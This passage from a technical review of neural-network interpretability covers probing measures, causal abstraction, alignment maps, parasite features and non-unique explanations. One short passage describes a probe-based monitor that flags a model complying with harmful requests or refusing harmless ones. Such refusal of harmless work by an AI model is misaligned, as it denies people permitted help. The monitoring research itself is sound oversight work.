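Here *H*(*T*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and *H*(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. We can't compute *H*(*T* | *R*) directly, but a probe that assigns a probability to each label gives an upper limit, because the average of −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct label is never below *H*(*T* | *R*). No probe can therefore overestimate the mutual information, apart from sampling error, and the best-performing probe gives the closest estimate. On this view, researchers should use the strongest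 probe they can train, and there is no difference between finding a property in the activations and learning the task.

An unlimited probe makes the question trivial. According to the data-processing inequality, a computation on some data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else. BERT, the language model that Pimentel and colleagues probed, computes its activations from the sentence alone, so they cannot carry more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If every sentence produces different activations, we could in principle recover the sentence from them, so they cannot carry less either. This equality assumes unlimited numerical precision. Under the same assumption, the activations of an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct would carry just as much of this information as BERT's. Pimentel and colleagues accept that probing for linguistic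 properties may then not be "a well grounded enterprise at all", and they call for a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

They also measured how much information BERT's activations add to a context-free embedding of the word. For parts of speech, they estimated that BERT did better than the embedding in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%. The true difference can never be negative, because we could recover the word from BERT's activation and look up its embedding. A negative estimate must therefore come from the probes or their limited training data. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that this method, which replaces the activations, is equivalent to Hewitt and Liang's, which replaces the labels, as long as the replacement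 is random.

### Description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov measure both how well a probe does and how much effort it needs. Suppose two people have the same list of activations, but only one has the labels, and she must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In the online version, she sends the first batch of labels uncompressed. Both people then train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far and continue, so the message is short only if the probe learns from few examples. In the variational version, she sends a description of the probe's weights along with the labels, so a complicated probe makes the message longer.

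Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large probe that had been unselective. From ELMo's context-free embeddings, it predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. This makes sense because a random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of "love" depends on whether the sentence uses it as a noun or a verb. But the real tags needed a shorter message, 163 kilobits against 267 with the variational method and 173 against 302 with the online method. This is because words that share a real tag have something in common that the probe can learn, whereas it has to learn each word's random tag separately.

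The length of the message still depends on which probe the two people agree to train.

### V-information

Earlier in 2020, Xu, Zhao and colleagues, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had proposed a definition that makes this dependence explicit. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input *x* into a probability for every possible value of *Y*. The family must also let a predictor ignore *x*. Let *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) be the lowest average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct value that predictors in V can reach or approach, and let *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) be the same quantity when they cannot see *X*. The V-information is

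*I*<sub>V</sub>(*X* → *Y*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

We can calculate it for the layer that outputs (*a*, *b*), with *Y* = *ab*. The product is +1 half the time, so *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y*) is 1 bit. A linear logistic probe computes a score *s* = *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and gives the correct label *y* the probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*ys*</sup>). Its loss on that input is log₂(1 + e<sup>−*ys*</sup>). This function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its average over the four inputs is at least its value at the average of *ys*. Since *y* = *ab*, and *a*² and *b*² are always 1,

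*ys* = *w*₁*b* + *w*₂*a* + *cab*.

The values of *a*, *b* and *ab* each average to zero, so *ys* does too. The average loss is therefore at least log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. A probe with all its weights at zero has a loss of exactly 1 bit, so *I*<sub>V</sub> = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

If the probe can multiply *a* by *b*, it can use *s* = *kab*. Then *ys* = *k* on every input, and the loss is log₂(1 + e<sup>−*k*</sup>), which is about 0.01 bits when *k* is 5 and approaches zero as *k* grows. The V-information is therefore 1 bit, which these probes approach but never reach. If we recode the layer as (*a*, *ab*), linear logistic probes get 1 bit about *ab* and 0 bits about *b*. Computation can thus create V-information, although it cannot create mutual information.

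The result of 0 bits is compatible with a linear classifier getting *ab* right in three cases out of four. The four values of *ys* add up to zero, so a probe that gets three cases right by a margin of 1 must get the fourth wrong by a margin of 3. Its average loss is about 1.44 bits, which is worse than guessing. The result changes if we allow probes that draw a straight line through activation space and report one probability for each side. The best of these separates (+1, +1) from the other three inputs and gives *ab* = +1 a probability of 1 for that input and 1/3 for the others, which yields about 0.31 bits. "Linear probe" is therefore an incomplete description criterion, because the answer also depends on how the probe turns scores into probabilities.

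*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a pointwise version of the measure, which assigns each input a value that can be negative. For the line-drawing probe, the value is 1 bit for (+1, +1), about 0.42 bits for each mixed pair and −0.58 bits for (−1, −1), where the probe would have predicted better without the layer.

Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate V-information reliably from a limited sample if the family is not too complex. But they leave the choice of family to the researcher.

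### Deriving the family from coordinate freedom

Lee and Kondor try to derive the family of probes from a principle. They require the family to be stable under affine maps, because models with identical outputs have final activations related by such a map. If the family contains a probe *f*(*h*), it must also contain *f*(*Dh* + *t*) for every invertible matrix *D* and every shift *t*. To keep the probes shallow, they also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, which means that adding two probes or multiplying one by a number gives another probe in the family, and that a fixed number of coefficients is enough to specify any probe. They prove that the only such families of continuous probes, apart from the one that contains only the zero function, are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Linear probes with a bias are the polynomials of degree 1 or less, and degree 2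 adds squares and pairwise products of neuron activations.

A small example shows why these conditions are so restrictive. If a family of probes for a single neuron contains *h*², it must also contain (*h* + 1)² and (*h* − 1)², and therefore their difference, 4*h*. It must then contain *h* and *h* + 1, and so their difference, the constant 1. With two neurons, the family must contain (*h*₁ + *h*₂)² as well as *h*₁² and *h*₂², and subtracting the last two from the first gives 2*h*₁*h*₂. So a family that contains a single square must contain every polynomial of degree 2 or less.

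The general proof has four steps.

1. A derivative is the limit of differences between shifted copies of a function. The family contains all the shifted copies and has finite dimension, so it also contains the derivatives.
2. In a finite-dimensional space with this property, every function is a sum of polynomials multiplied by exponentials such as e<sup>*μh*</sup>, where *μ* may be a complex number.
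3. Stretching the activation by a factor *t* turns e<sup>*μh*</sup> into e<sup>*tμh*</sup>. Unless *μ* is zero, every *t* gives a new independent function, and the family would need infinitely many dimensions. Only polynomials remain.
4. Changes of axes turn one polynomial of the highest degree into all the others of that degree, and derivatives supply the lower degrees.

The theorem's requirement of a linear space excludes some families of probes that are stable under affine maps. Probes with one ReLU hidden layer of fixed size are stable because their first layer of weights can absorb the change, but the sum of two such probes generally needs a larger hidden layer. Lee and Kondor's own experiments also use a family that is not a linear space. A full quadratic probe on an activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million coefficients, so they mostly use a smaller "rank-1" probe, which multiplies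 two linear readings of the activation and adds a linear term.

In a synthetic test with *a* and *b* embedded in 64 dimensions, a linear probe classified *ab* with a balanced accuracy of 0.501, and a full quadratic probe scored 1.000. A linear classifier can score 0.75 on this test, but training a probe to minimise the logistic loss does not favour that classifier, because the loss is lowest when the weights are zero.

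Lee and Kondor also tested whether probes could tell if a subject and a verb agree in number, using three Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They first trained 30 linear probes on the activations of single words, then trained a second probe on the 60 scores these gave for a subject and a verb. With a linear second probe, AUROC was 0.733 in the smallest model and 0.755 in the largest. With a rank-1 probe, it was 0.901 and 0.955, respectively. The full quadratic probe, which includes rank-1 probes as special cases, reached only 0.819 to 0.872 across the three models because it overfitted its training data.

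These gains show that agreement is easy to compute from properties that linear probes can read, but not that the models had computed it. To stop the probes from recognising the sentence, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of each pair from different sentences, so the models had never processed the two words together.

That may not matter for a monitor. A developer might want an alarm when a model either complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one, which is an XOR of whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses. On this task, the rank-1 probe raised AUROC from 0.906 to 0.976.

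The theorem does not determine the probe's degree, which affects whether we count *ab* as represented. From the layer (*a*, *b*), a degree-2 probe can decode all 16 yes-or-no properties definable from *a* and *b*, including *ab*, because each is a weighted sum of 1, *a*, *b* and *ab*. Lee and Kondor found tasks for every degree from 2 to 8 on which a probe of one degree less stayed at chance. On any finite set of distinct activations, a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labels. Researchers therefore still have to choose how strong a probe to allow, now by choosing its degree. The symmetry behind the theorem is also exact only for the final activation, so the case for polynomial probes is weaker in the middle layers, where researchers often use them.

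### Encoding probes

Probe scores for different properties are hard to compare even when the probe family is fixed. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the speech model wav2vec2. At the best layer for each property, the probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score for speakers doesn't mean that speaker identity has more influence on the activations.

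They therefore reverse the direction with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of properties. In their experiments, these properties cover acoustics, speech sounds, the speaker, grammar and words. The probe uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Its score is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the probe fails to predict. The researchers then drop one set of properties, refit the probe and record how much the unexplained variance rises.

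This procedure also helps separate properties that tend to occur together. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so an ordinary probe for parts of speech may be detecting the word instead. If dropping the part of speech from the list makes the prediction worse even though the words are still there, the part of speech contributes something the words don't. Shen and colleagues found that grammar and words contributed independently, while the speaker's contribution varied strongly with the model's training objective and the dataset.

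A drawback of encoding probes, however, is that their scores depend on the layer's coordinates. Suppose we predict the layer (*a*, *b*) from the properties *a* and *b*, and dropping either property leaves half the variance unexplained. If we stretch the first neuron tenfold and adjust the later weights to compensate, the two neurons have variances of 100 and 1. Dropping *a* now leaves 99% of the variance unexplained and dropping *b* leaves 1%, although the network's output and the best decoding scores are unchanged. Scoring each neuron separately and averaging the scores would remove the effect of stretching but not the effect of rotation.

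The result also depends on which properties are on the list. Linear regression on *a* and *b* explains all the variance of the layer (*a*, *b*) but only half the variance of (*a*, *ab*). Shen and colleagues also note that their method, like ordinary probing, is observational and cannot show what the network uses.

### When a probe fails

Xu and colleagues prove that if a property is independent of the activations, its V-information is zero for every family of predictors. But zero V-information for one family doesn't imply independence, since linear logistic probes get 0 bits about *ab* from a layer that determines it completely. A probe may therefore fail because the property is absent, because it is in a format the probe can't read, or because the probe had too little training data.

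When a linear probe does badly, trying a stronger probe helps check whether the linear format is the reason. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compares linear probes with probes that have one hidden layer. Adding the hidden layer barely changed the score where the linear probe did well (from 0.961 to 0.969 in one transformer layer) and generally didn't improve it where the linear probe did badly (from 0.560 to 0.525 in one case). This makes it less likely that the linear format caused the low scores, although a property could be present in a form that neither probe can detect.

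*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how hard it is to interpret a null result. It tests whether a language model's activations, recorded before it answers, contain information about the routes it does not choose in simple worlds described in the prompt. The first probe got 2.0% of 293 pairs right, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice got 19.5%. The prompt evidently contained usable information about the unchosen routes, so the low score may reflect a poor probe.

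A later analysis found a flaw that could have produced a false success, because a decoder that identifies the chosen route can sometimes name the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the model's choice and the activations for the candidate routes were identical, but the correct answer differed. A decoder that uses only the identical parts must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right exactly half the time. Sion also had to correct the chance level. A decoder that guesses independently in each world gets both right a quarter of the time, but one that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time. Sion therefore scored each world separately, with chance at 0.5.

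The new probe passed its positive controls, which test whether it can detect information known to be present, and then scored 0.521 on the unchosen routes (*p* = 0.18). Sion does not conclude that the model does not represent these routes. Judging from the *p*-value, a true accuracy of about 0.54 would also fit the data, and another probe or another part of the model might give a different result.

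## Do interventions settle what a network represents?

Because a probe can decode a property that the network never uses, interpretability researchers turned to interventions. If changing a state alters the network's behaviour exactly as a hypothesis predicts, the state seems to play the role that the hypothesis gives it. The argument about how powerful a probe should be also applies to interventions, although they seemed to avoid it by testing the network's own behaviour. Researchers first have to find the part of the activation to change, and the function they use to find it can be too powerful in the same way as a probe.

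### Causal abstraction

The main theory behind these experiments is causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler algorithm. It treats both as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing each variable from others. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two can be translated so that interventions have the same effects in both. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* as

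*τ*(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is an intervention on the network and *ω*(*i*) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function *τ* translates states of the network into states of the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

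The matching task has two shapes, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two faces, *x*₃ and *x*₄, and the network must decide whether (*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄). One algorithm for this computes *a* for the shapes and *b* for the faces, each +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, then multiplies them. In the simplest kind of abstraction, called constructive abstraction, each variable in the algorithm has its own group of neurons. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small network built by hand. Its first hidden layer has one pair of neurons for the shapes, which output ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), and a similar pair for the faces. If the shapes match, both neurons in the first pair output 0, and if they differ, exactly one output is positive. The first pair therefore stands for *a*, which is +1 when the two outputs are equal and −1 when they are not.

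Researchers test such a proposal with an interchange intervention, or swap. They run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, and then run it on the base again with the neurons for one variable set to their values from the source. Suppose both pairs match in the base and neither matches in the source, so the correct answer for both inputs is +1. If we swap *a*, the algorithm combines *a* = −1 from the source with *b* = +1 from the base and outputs −1. The network should output −1 too, although it outputs +1 on both of the original inputs. A swap that only copied over the source's answer would produce +1 and fail the test.

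Interchange-intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. A swap inserts only values that the network produces for some input. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that perfect agreement on swaps is a restricted form of constructive abstraction, so it does not guarantee agreement when a researcher inserts other values.

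### Distributed alignment search

A trained network often spreads a variable over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function *φ* that recodes the layer's activation in new coordinates. They recode the base and source activations, replace the base coordinates that stand for the variable with those from the source, undo the recoding and run the rest of the network.

Suppose that a layer outputs (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*). With the same base and source as before, its activations are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Swapping the first neuron turns the base activation into the source activation, so the network outputs +1, which is wrong. Swapping the second neuron changes nothing. But the map

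*φ*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ((*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2, (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2)

recovers (*a*, *b*), which is (1, 1) for the base and (−1, −1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate gives (−1, 1), and undoing the recoding gives (0, −2). This is the activation the layer produces when the shapes differ and the faces match, so the network outputs −1, as the algorithm predicts.

Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns the map from examples. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable. Training then repeats three steps:

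1. Choose a base and a source, and use the algorithm to compute the correct output after the swap.
2. Perform the swap in the network with the current map, and measure how much probability the network gives to that output.
3. Adjust the map by gradient descent to raise that probability, without changing the network's weights.

Finally, the researcher measures IIA on swaps not used in training. The correct outputs come from the algorithm, so training favours any map that makes the network behave like the algorithm, whatever the map does to the activations.

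Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations (in practice, orthogonal matrices, which also include reflections). This assumes that the network stores variables along straight directions in activation space (the linear representation hypothesis). The restriction also makes the result depend on the layer's coordinates. Suppose we stretch the first neuron tenfold, so that the layer outputs (10(*a* + *b*), *a* − *b*). Changing *a* now moves the activation in the direction (10, 1), but to measure *a* without *b* we need the direction (1, 10). With a rotation, we read and write a coordinate along the same direction, so we cannot swap *a* and leave *b* unchanged. We can do this with a general invertible matrix, which allows the two directions to differ. This fits a result in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) that an abstraction carries over to a recoded network as long as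 the researcher may combine the alignment with the recoding.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens without any limit on the alignment map. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that we could put them in a numbered list, even an endless one.
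- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, for each possible output there is some activation that makes the rest of the network choose it without a tie.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in an order that fits the computation, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. The set of possible texts is countable, and Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in a model with a large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that it rarely does in practice.

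A network with only four inputs illustrates the idea of the proof. The map recodes the activation for input *k* as (*k*, *k*), so either coordinate identifies the input. The first coordinate stands for the algorithm's variable and the second is left over. If input 1 is the base and input 3 is the source, the swap produces the code (3, 1), which no input produces by itself. The code determines what the algorithm would output, since the variable has its value from input 3 and everything else comes from input 1. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network give that output, and we define the map so that undoing the recoding turns (3, 1) into that activation. We do the same for the other eleven mixed codes, using a different activation each time so that the map stays reversible. Every swap between different inputs then gives the algorithm's answer.

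The general proof works through the layers one at a time, and the leftover coordinate in each layer stores a full record of the earlier variables. There are always enough unused activations, because swaps produce only countably many codes, while uncountably many activations lead to each output. There are uncountably many because networks are continuous, so an activation that produces an output without a tie is surrounded by a region of activations that produce the same output.

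The map in this proof is a look-up table of the algorithm's answers. In runs without a swap, undoing the recoding restores the original activation and the network gives its own answer, so the proof needs the fifth assumption for these runs. When the base and source differ, the correct answer can come from the map, so a network can score a high IIA on a task it cannot do.

### Experiments on untrained and failing networks

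The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They compared orthogonal matrices, reversible neural networks of various sizes, and maps that keep the original neurons.

For the matching task, each shape or face was a list of four numbers, and the network had three layers and more than 99% accuracy. With orthogonal matrices as the map, IIA for the algorithm that computes *a* and *b* fell substantially in the third layer, but with a reversible network as the map, it was close to perfect in all three layers. A researcher who used only orthogonal matrices might conclude that the network had combined the two variables by the third layer. The most complex map reached over 80% IIA even when the network being studied had random weights. The theorem does not strictly cover this experiment, because the inputs were real numbers, which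 are not countable.

One algorithm's IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm copies all of *x*₁ into a variable and computes the answer from that copy and the other inputs. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the reversible network was too small to align it, because further tests suggested that the hidden layers did preserve *x*₁.

They also studied indirect object identification, a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "Anna and Ben were at the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The correct continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has a single variable that records whether the names repeat in the same order (Anna, Ben, Anna, Ben) or in reverse (Anna, Ben, Ben, Anna), and uses that to choose the name.

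Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. They could align the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. They could also align it with the trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which had not learned the task, although less accurately than with the untrained versions. They suggest that the activations of small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to recover.

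The largest model began to do the task around training step 3,000, but a map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well, with a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

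### Which alignment maps are evidence?

A natural reply is that a map should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, IIA on the test set was low, which suggests that the map had learned to handle particular names. But there is no general rule for how different the test cases must be, and a map that works for new names might still fail for new kinds of sentence.

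Geiger, Harding and Icard also argue that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are hard to find, and say that even multilayered reversible networks failed to learn them. That seems true only for the algorithm that copies *x*₁. Reversible networks learned maps for the other algorithms on the matching task, and they learned maps for the names task even when the language model was untrained.

The complexity of the map may be informative. An untrained Pythia model needed a deep map and the trained version a much simpler one, so the trained model seems to do some of the computation that the map had to do before training. We might then count an algorithm as part of the network only if a simple map is enough. Sutter and colleagues find this idea appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Even linear maps may have learned part of the task, since their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's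 accuracy on it. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss variables stored in another form, but if they don't limit the complexity of the maps, the test is trivial. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and it resembles the earlier choice between simple and powerful probes.

How much a linear restriction would miss is an empirical question. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as the size of the vector along that direction. Several symbols can therefore share one line, and no linear map separates them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model, but they and Sutter and colleagues partly disagree about what "linear" means. A language model arranges the days of the week in a circle, which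 Sutter and colleagues count as a non-linear representation and Geiger, Harding and Icard describe as a linear feature with more than one dimension.

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to a class of allowed recodings. A network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after one of these recodings. They are willing to allow every recoding, and accept that, under the theorem's assumptions, a network then implements every algorithm for its task. They do so because even a strange alignment gives control over the network. For each change to the algorithm's variables, it specifies a change to the network that has the predicted effect. But they deny that every alignment gives a good explanation.

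They discuss a circuit that computes whether the shapes match, then gets the final answer directly from all four objects. In the earlier notation, the circuit stores (*a*, *ab*) and outputs the second number. It never computes *b* as a separate step. But the map *φ*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*h*₁, *h*₁*h*₂) turns (*a*, *ab*) into (*a*, *b*). If we replace *a* with a source value *a*′ and undo the recoding, we get (*a*′, *a*′*b*), and the circuit outputs *a*′*b*. The algorithm that computes *b* therefore has an IIA of 100%.

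No linear map achieves this. With a linear map, a swap adds a vector to the base activation that depends only on the difference between source and base. Consider two swaps of *a*:

| Base (*a*, *ab*) | Source (*a*, *ab*) | Difference | Output before swap | Output the algorithm predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | −1 | 1 |

The difference is the same in both rows, so a linear map must change the second number by the same amount in both. But to succeed, it would have to lower that number in the first row and raise it in the second. Whether the circuit counts as computing *b* therefore depends on which maps we allow, just as whether a probe could decode *b* from (*a*, *ab*) depended on whether it could multiply.

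Geiger, Harding and Icard propose judging explanations by what they predict. We usually see only a small part of a system's behaviour, and we want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces, and we say she does this by computing *a* and *b* and comparing them. If she can tell up from down, she should also manage the task with shapes and arrows, because the arrows only have to set *b* in the same way as the faces did. An alignment that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect this. A 2025 study by Huang and colleagues found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models behaved on altered versions of a task. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this study, but they expect the best restriction to vary with the task and the kind of system, and do not conclude that linear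 maps are always right.

Prediction also matters for whether a state can misrepresent something. Suppose a network solves the matching task but treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. An algorithm with this mistake as a rule would match the network perfectly, and under that description the network's internal state is never wrong. To say that the network misrepresents the faces, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without that rule, even though its IIA is lower, so the highest IIA does not decide what the state represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that simplicity could justify this preference, as could the fact that a larger system treats the output as an error and tends to correct it.

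### Dormant pathways

Even a linear intervention can work through a mechanism that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion in a 2024 paper on swapping subspaces, which are sets of directions in activation space.

Suppose that one neuron outputs +1 or −1 depending on some property of the input, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron outputs 0 on all ordinary inputs, but would change the network's answer if it were active. We run the network on a base input, where the two neurons' activations are (−1, 0), and swap in values from a source input, where they are (1, 0). Swapping either neuron or both doesn't change the answer. But if we swap only the component along the diagonal between the two axes, we add 1 to each neuron, which is half the difference in the first. The result is (0, 1), so the second neuron is active and the answer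 changes. This seems to show that the network uses the property, but the property affects the answer only because of the swap.

Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on the network's null space, the directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly in the null space. For example, if two neurons both output *a* and the next layer reads only the second, their layer represents *a* along the diagonal. As in the results Makelov and colleagues criticized, swapping along the diagonal changes an ignored neuron, but here the second neuron carries *a* in ordinary runs. Wu and colleagues also argued that whether such results are unfaithful depends on which definition of causality we use.

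The two examples show why the null space alone is a poor test. They differ in whether the second neuron varies with the property when nobody intervenes. This difference matters for claims about how the network normally produces its answers. If a researcher only wants to control the output, the dormant route may be good enough.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues show that the problem can arise without a dormant neuron. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine or feminine and has no effect on later layers. Suppose this neuron outputs −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and that another direction in the model controls the verb. Its value is −1 for singular subjects, and positive values produce a plural verb. If the base sentence is about a man and the source sentence is about a woman, a swap along the diagonal between the two directions adds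 2 to both coordinates. The verb coordinate rises from −1 to 1, and the model continues with "are" instead of "is". It looks as though the subject's gender controls whether the verb is plural, which no competent model of English should compute. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination of directions a parasite feature. Unlike the dormant neuron, the verb direction is active in normal use, because it responds to plural subjects.

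General linear maps make such combinations easier to build because they can read along one direction and write along another. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible matrix can link a direction that separates two groups of inputs to one that steers the output, if the groups are separated clearly enough. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasite features in trained models. They used maps that rotate the activation, apply a general 2 × 2 matrix to two of the new coordinates, and swap one of those two. In Pythia-1B, these maps made the subject's gender control the verb's number more strongly than rotations alone did.

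A more worrying case concerns a hypothesis that researchers had seriously considered, that Llama-3.1-8B stores whether the ones digits carry a 1 into the tens column when it adds two-digit numbers. Earlier work could not align this variable with the model using rotations, but the slightly more general maps succeeded. To find out why, Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations to points throughout the two-dimensional space the map had found. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. They could also link the carry direction to changes other than ten, which suggests that the connection came from the map. By contrast, when they aligned the model's real subject-verb agreement, the ordinary activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

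Removing the two-dimensional space lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random spaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13. The model can therefore add almost as well without this space, although the drop is somewhat larger than we would expect from removing a random one. Sutter, Yao and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for a missing part, so a small drop does not prove that the model wasn't using it.

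They define a parasite feature as a link between two directions that are causally independent in the network, but have no general definition of this independence. For gender and verb number, they can rely on what we know about English grammar. In addition, a model could plausibly compute a carry or manage without one, so researchers need evidence of how the model normally works, which a high IIA does not provide.

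## Does a fixed criterion yield a single explanation?

Researchers may disagree about what a network represents only because they use different probes or alignment maps. If so, agreeing on a single criterion might resolve the disagreement. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough to search almost exhaustively and counting the explanations that met the field's usual criteria.

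In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely under stated assumptions. By analogy, an explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards. Interpretability researchers often write as if explanations were identifiable, using phrases such as "the curve circuit" or "discover the circuit".

Several explanations of a network can be valid without conflict if they answer different questions or describe it at different levels of detail. Méloux and colleagues therefore hold the question and the level of detail fixed. They call two explanations incompatible if the explanations propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

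### Two ways to search for an explanation

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. A circuit is a subset of the network's neurons and connections that links input to output. Researchers run the circuit alone and measure its circuit error, the share of inputs on which its output differs from the full network's. They then look for a mapping from the activations of the circuit's neurons to the values of an algorithm's variables.

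The mapping has to be consistent. Suppose the algorithm is made of logic gates, and one gate takes its inputs from two earlier ones. We can translate the activations of the two earlier neurons into 0s and 1s and apply the gate to them. Or we can let the network compute the activation of the next neuron and translate that. The mapping is consistent if both routes always give the same value.

The other strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, as in distributed alignment search. The criterion is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and a perfect mapping scores 100%.

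### One XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output to compute XOR. The inputs were 0s and 1s with a little random noise. They first searched for circuits and found 85 with zero circuit error. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each in terms of logic gates, or about 45,500 explanations in total. This is an undercount because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons.

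Starting from algorithms, the researchers tried only two candidates on this network, and both fitted perfectly. Together, the two algorithms had 159 perfect mappings to the network, even after excluding any mapping contained in a larger one.

An example from another XOR network of the same size shows how two of these explanations can conflict. They describe the same circuit, and both use the gates NAND, which is 0 only when both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only when both inputs are 0:

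| Inputs | NAND | NOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both explanations, the circuit computes XOR by checking that NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The circuit's first hidden layer has two neurons, *P* and *Q*. In one explanation, *P* is the NAND gate and *Q* is the NOR gate, and in the other, the gates are the other way around.

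Both readings are possible because each neuron has three levels of activation. *P* is above 0.321 when both inputs are 0, below −0.003 when both are 1, and in between when the inputs differ. *P* is therefore a NAND gate if we count every activation above −0.003 as a 1, and a NOR gate if we count only those above 0.321. The same goes for *Q*, with thresholds of 0.230 and 0.693.

The two readings agree on every ordinary input, but they predict different outputs for some swaps. Suppose we run the network on (1, 1) but replace only the activation of *P* with its value from a run on (0, 0). If *P* is the NAND gate, NAND changes to 1 while NOR stays at 0, so the output should be 1. If *P* is the NOR gate, NOR changes to 1 while NAND stays at 0, so the output should be 0. The swap must therefore refute one of the readings. Both passed because the search for interpretations used only activations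 from ordinary runs.

But testing with swaps does not always leave a single explanation. In the same network, four of the 56 XOR formulas that Méloux and colleagues listed had perfect IIA, with twelve mappings in total. One formula combines a NAND gate with an OR gate, and the OR gate could be in either of two neurons.

Some of the twelve explanations are also hard to tell apart. A second formula combines AND with NOR and negates the result. It uses the same neurons as the first but treats each as the opposite gate, with AND in place of NAND and NOR in place of OR. The two formulas are logically equivalent at each step, so we could reasonably call them one algorithm written in two ways. To count a network's explanations, we need a rule for when two of them are the same.

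### Width, number of tasks and digits

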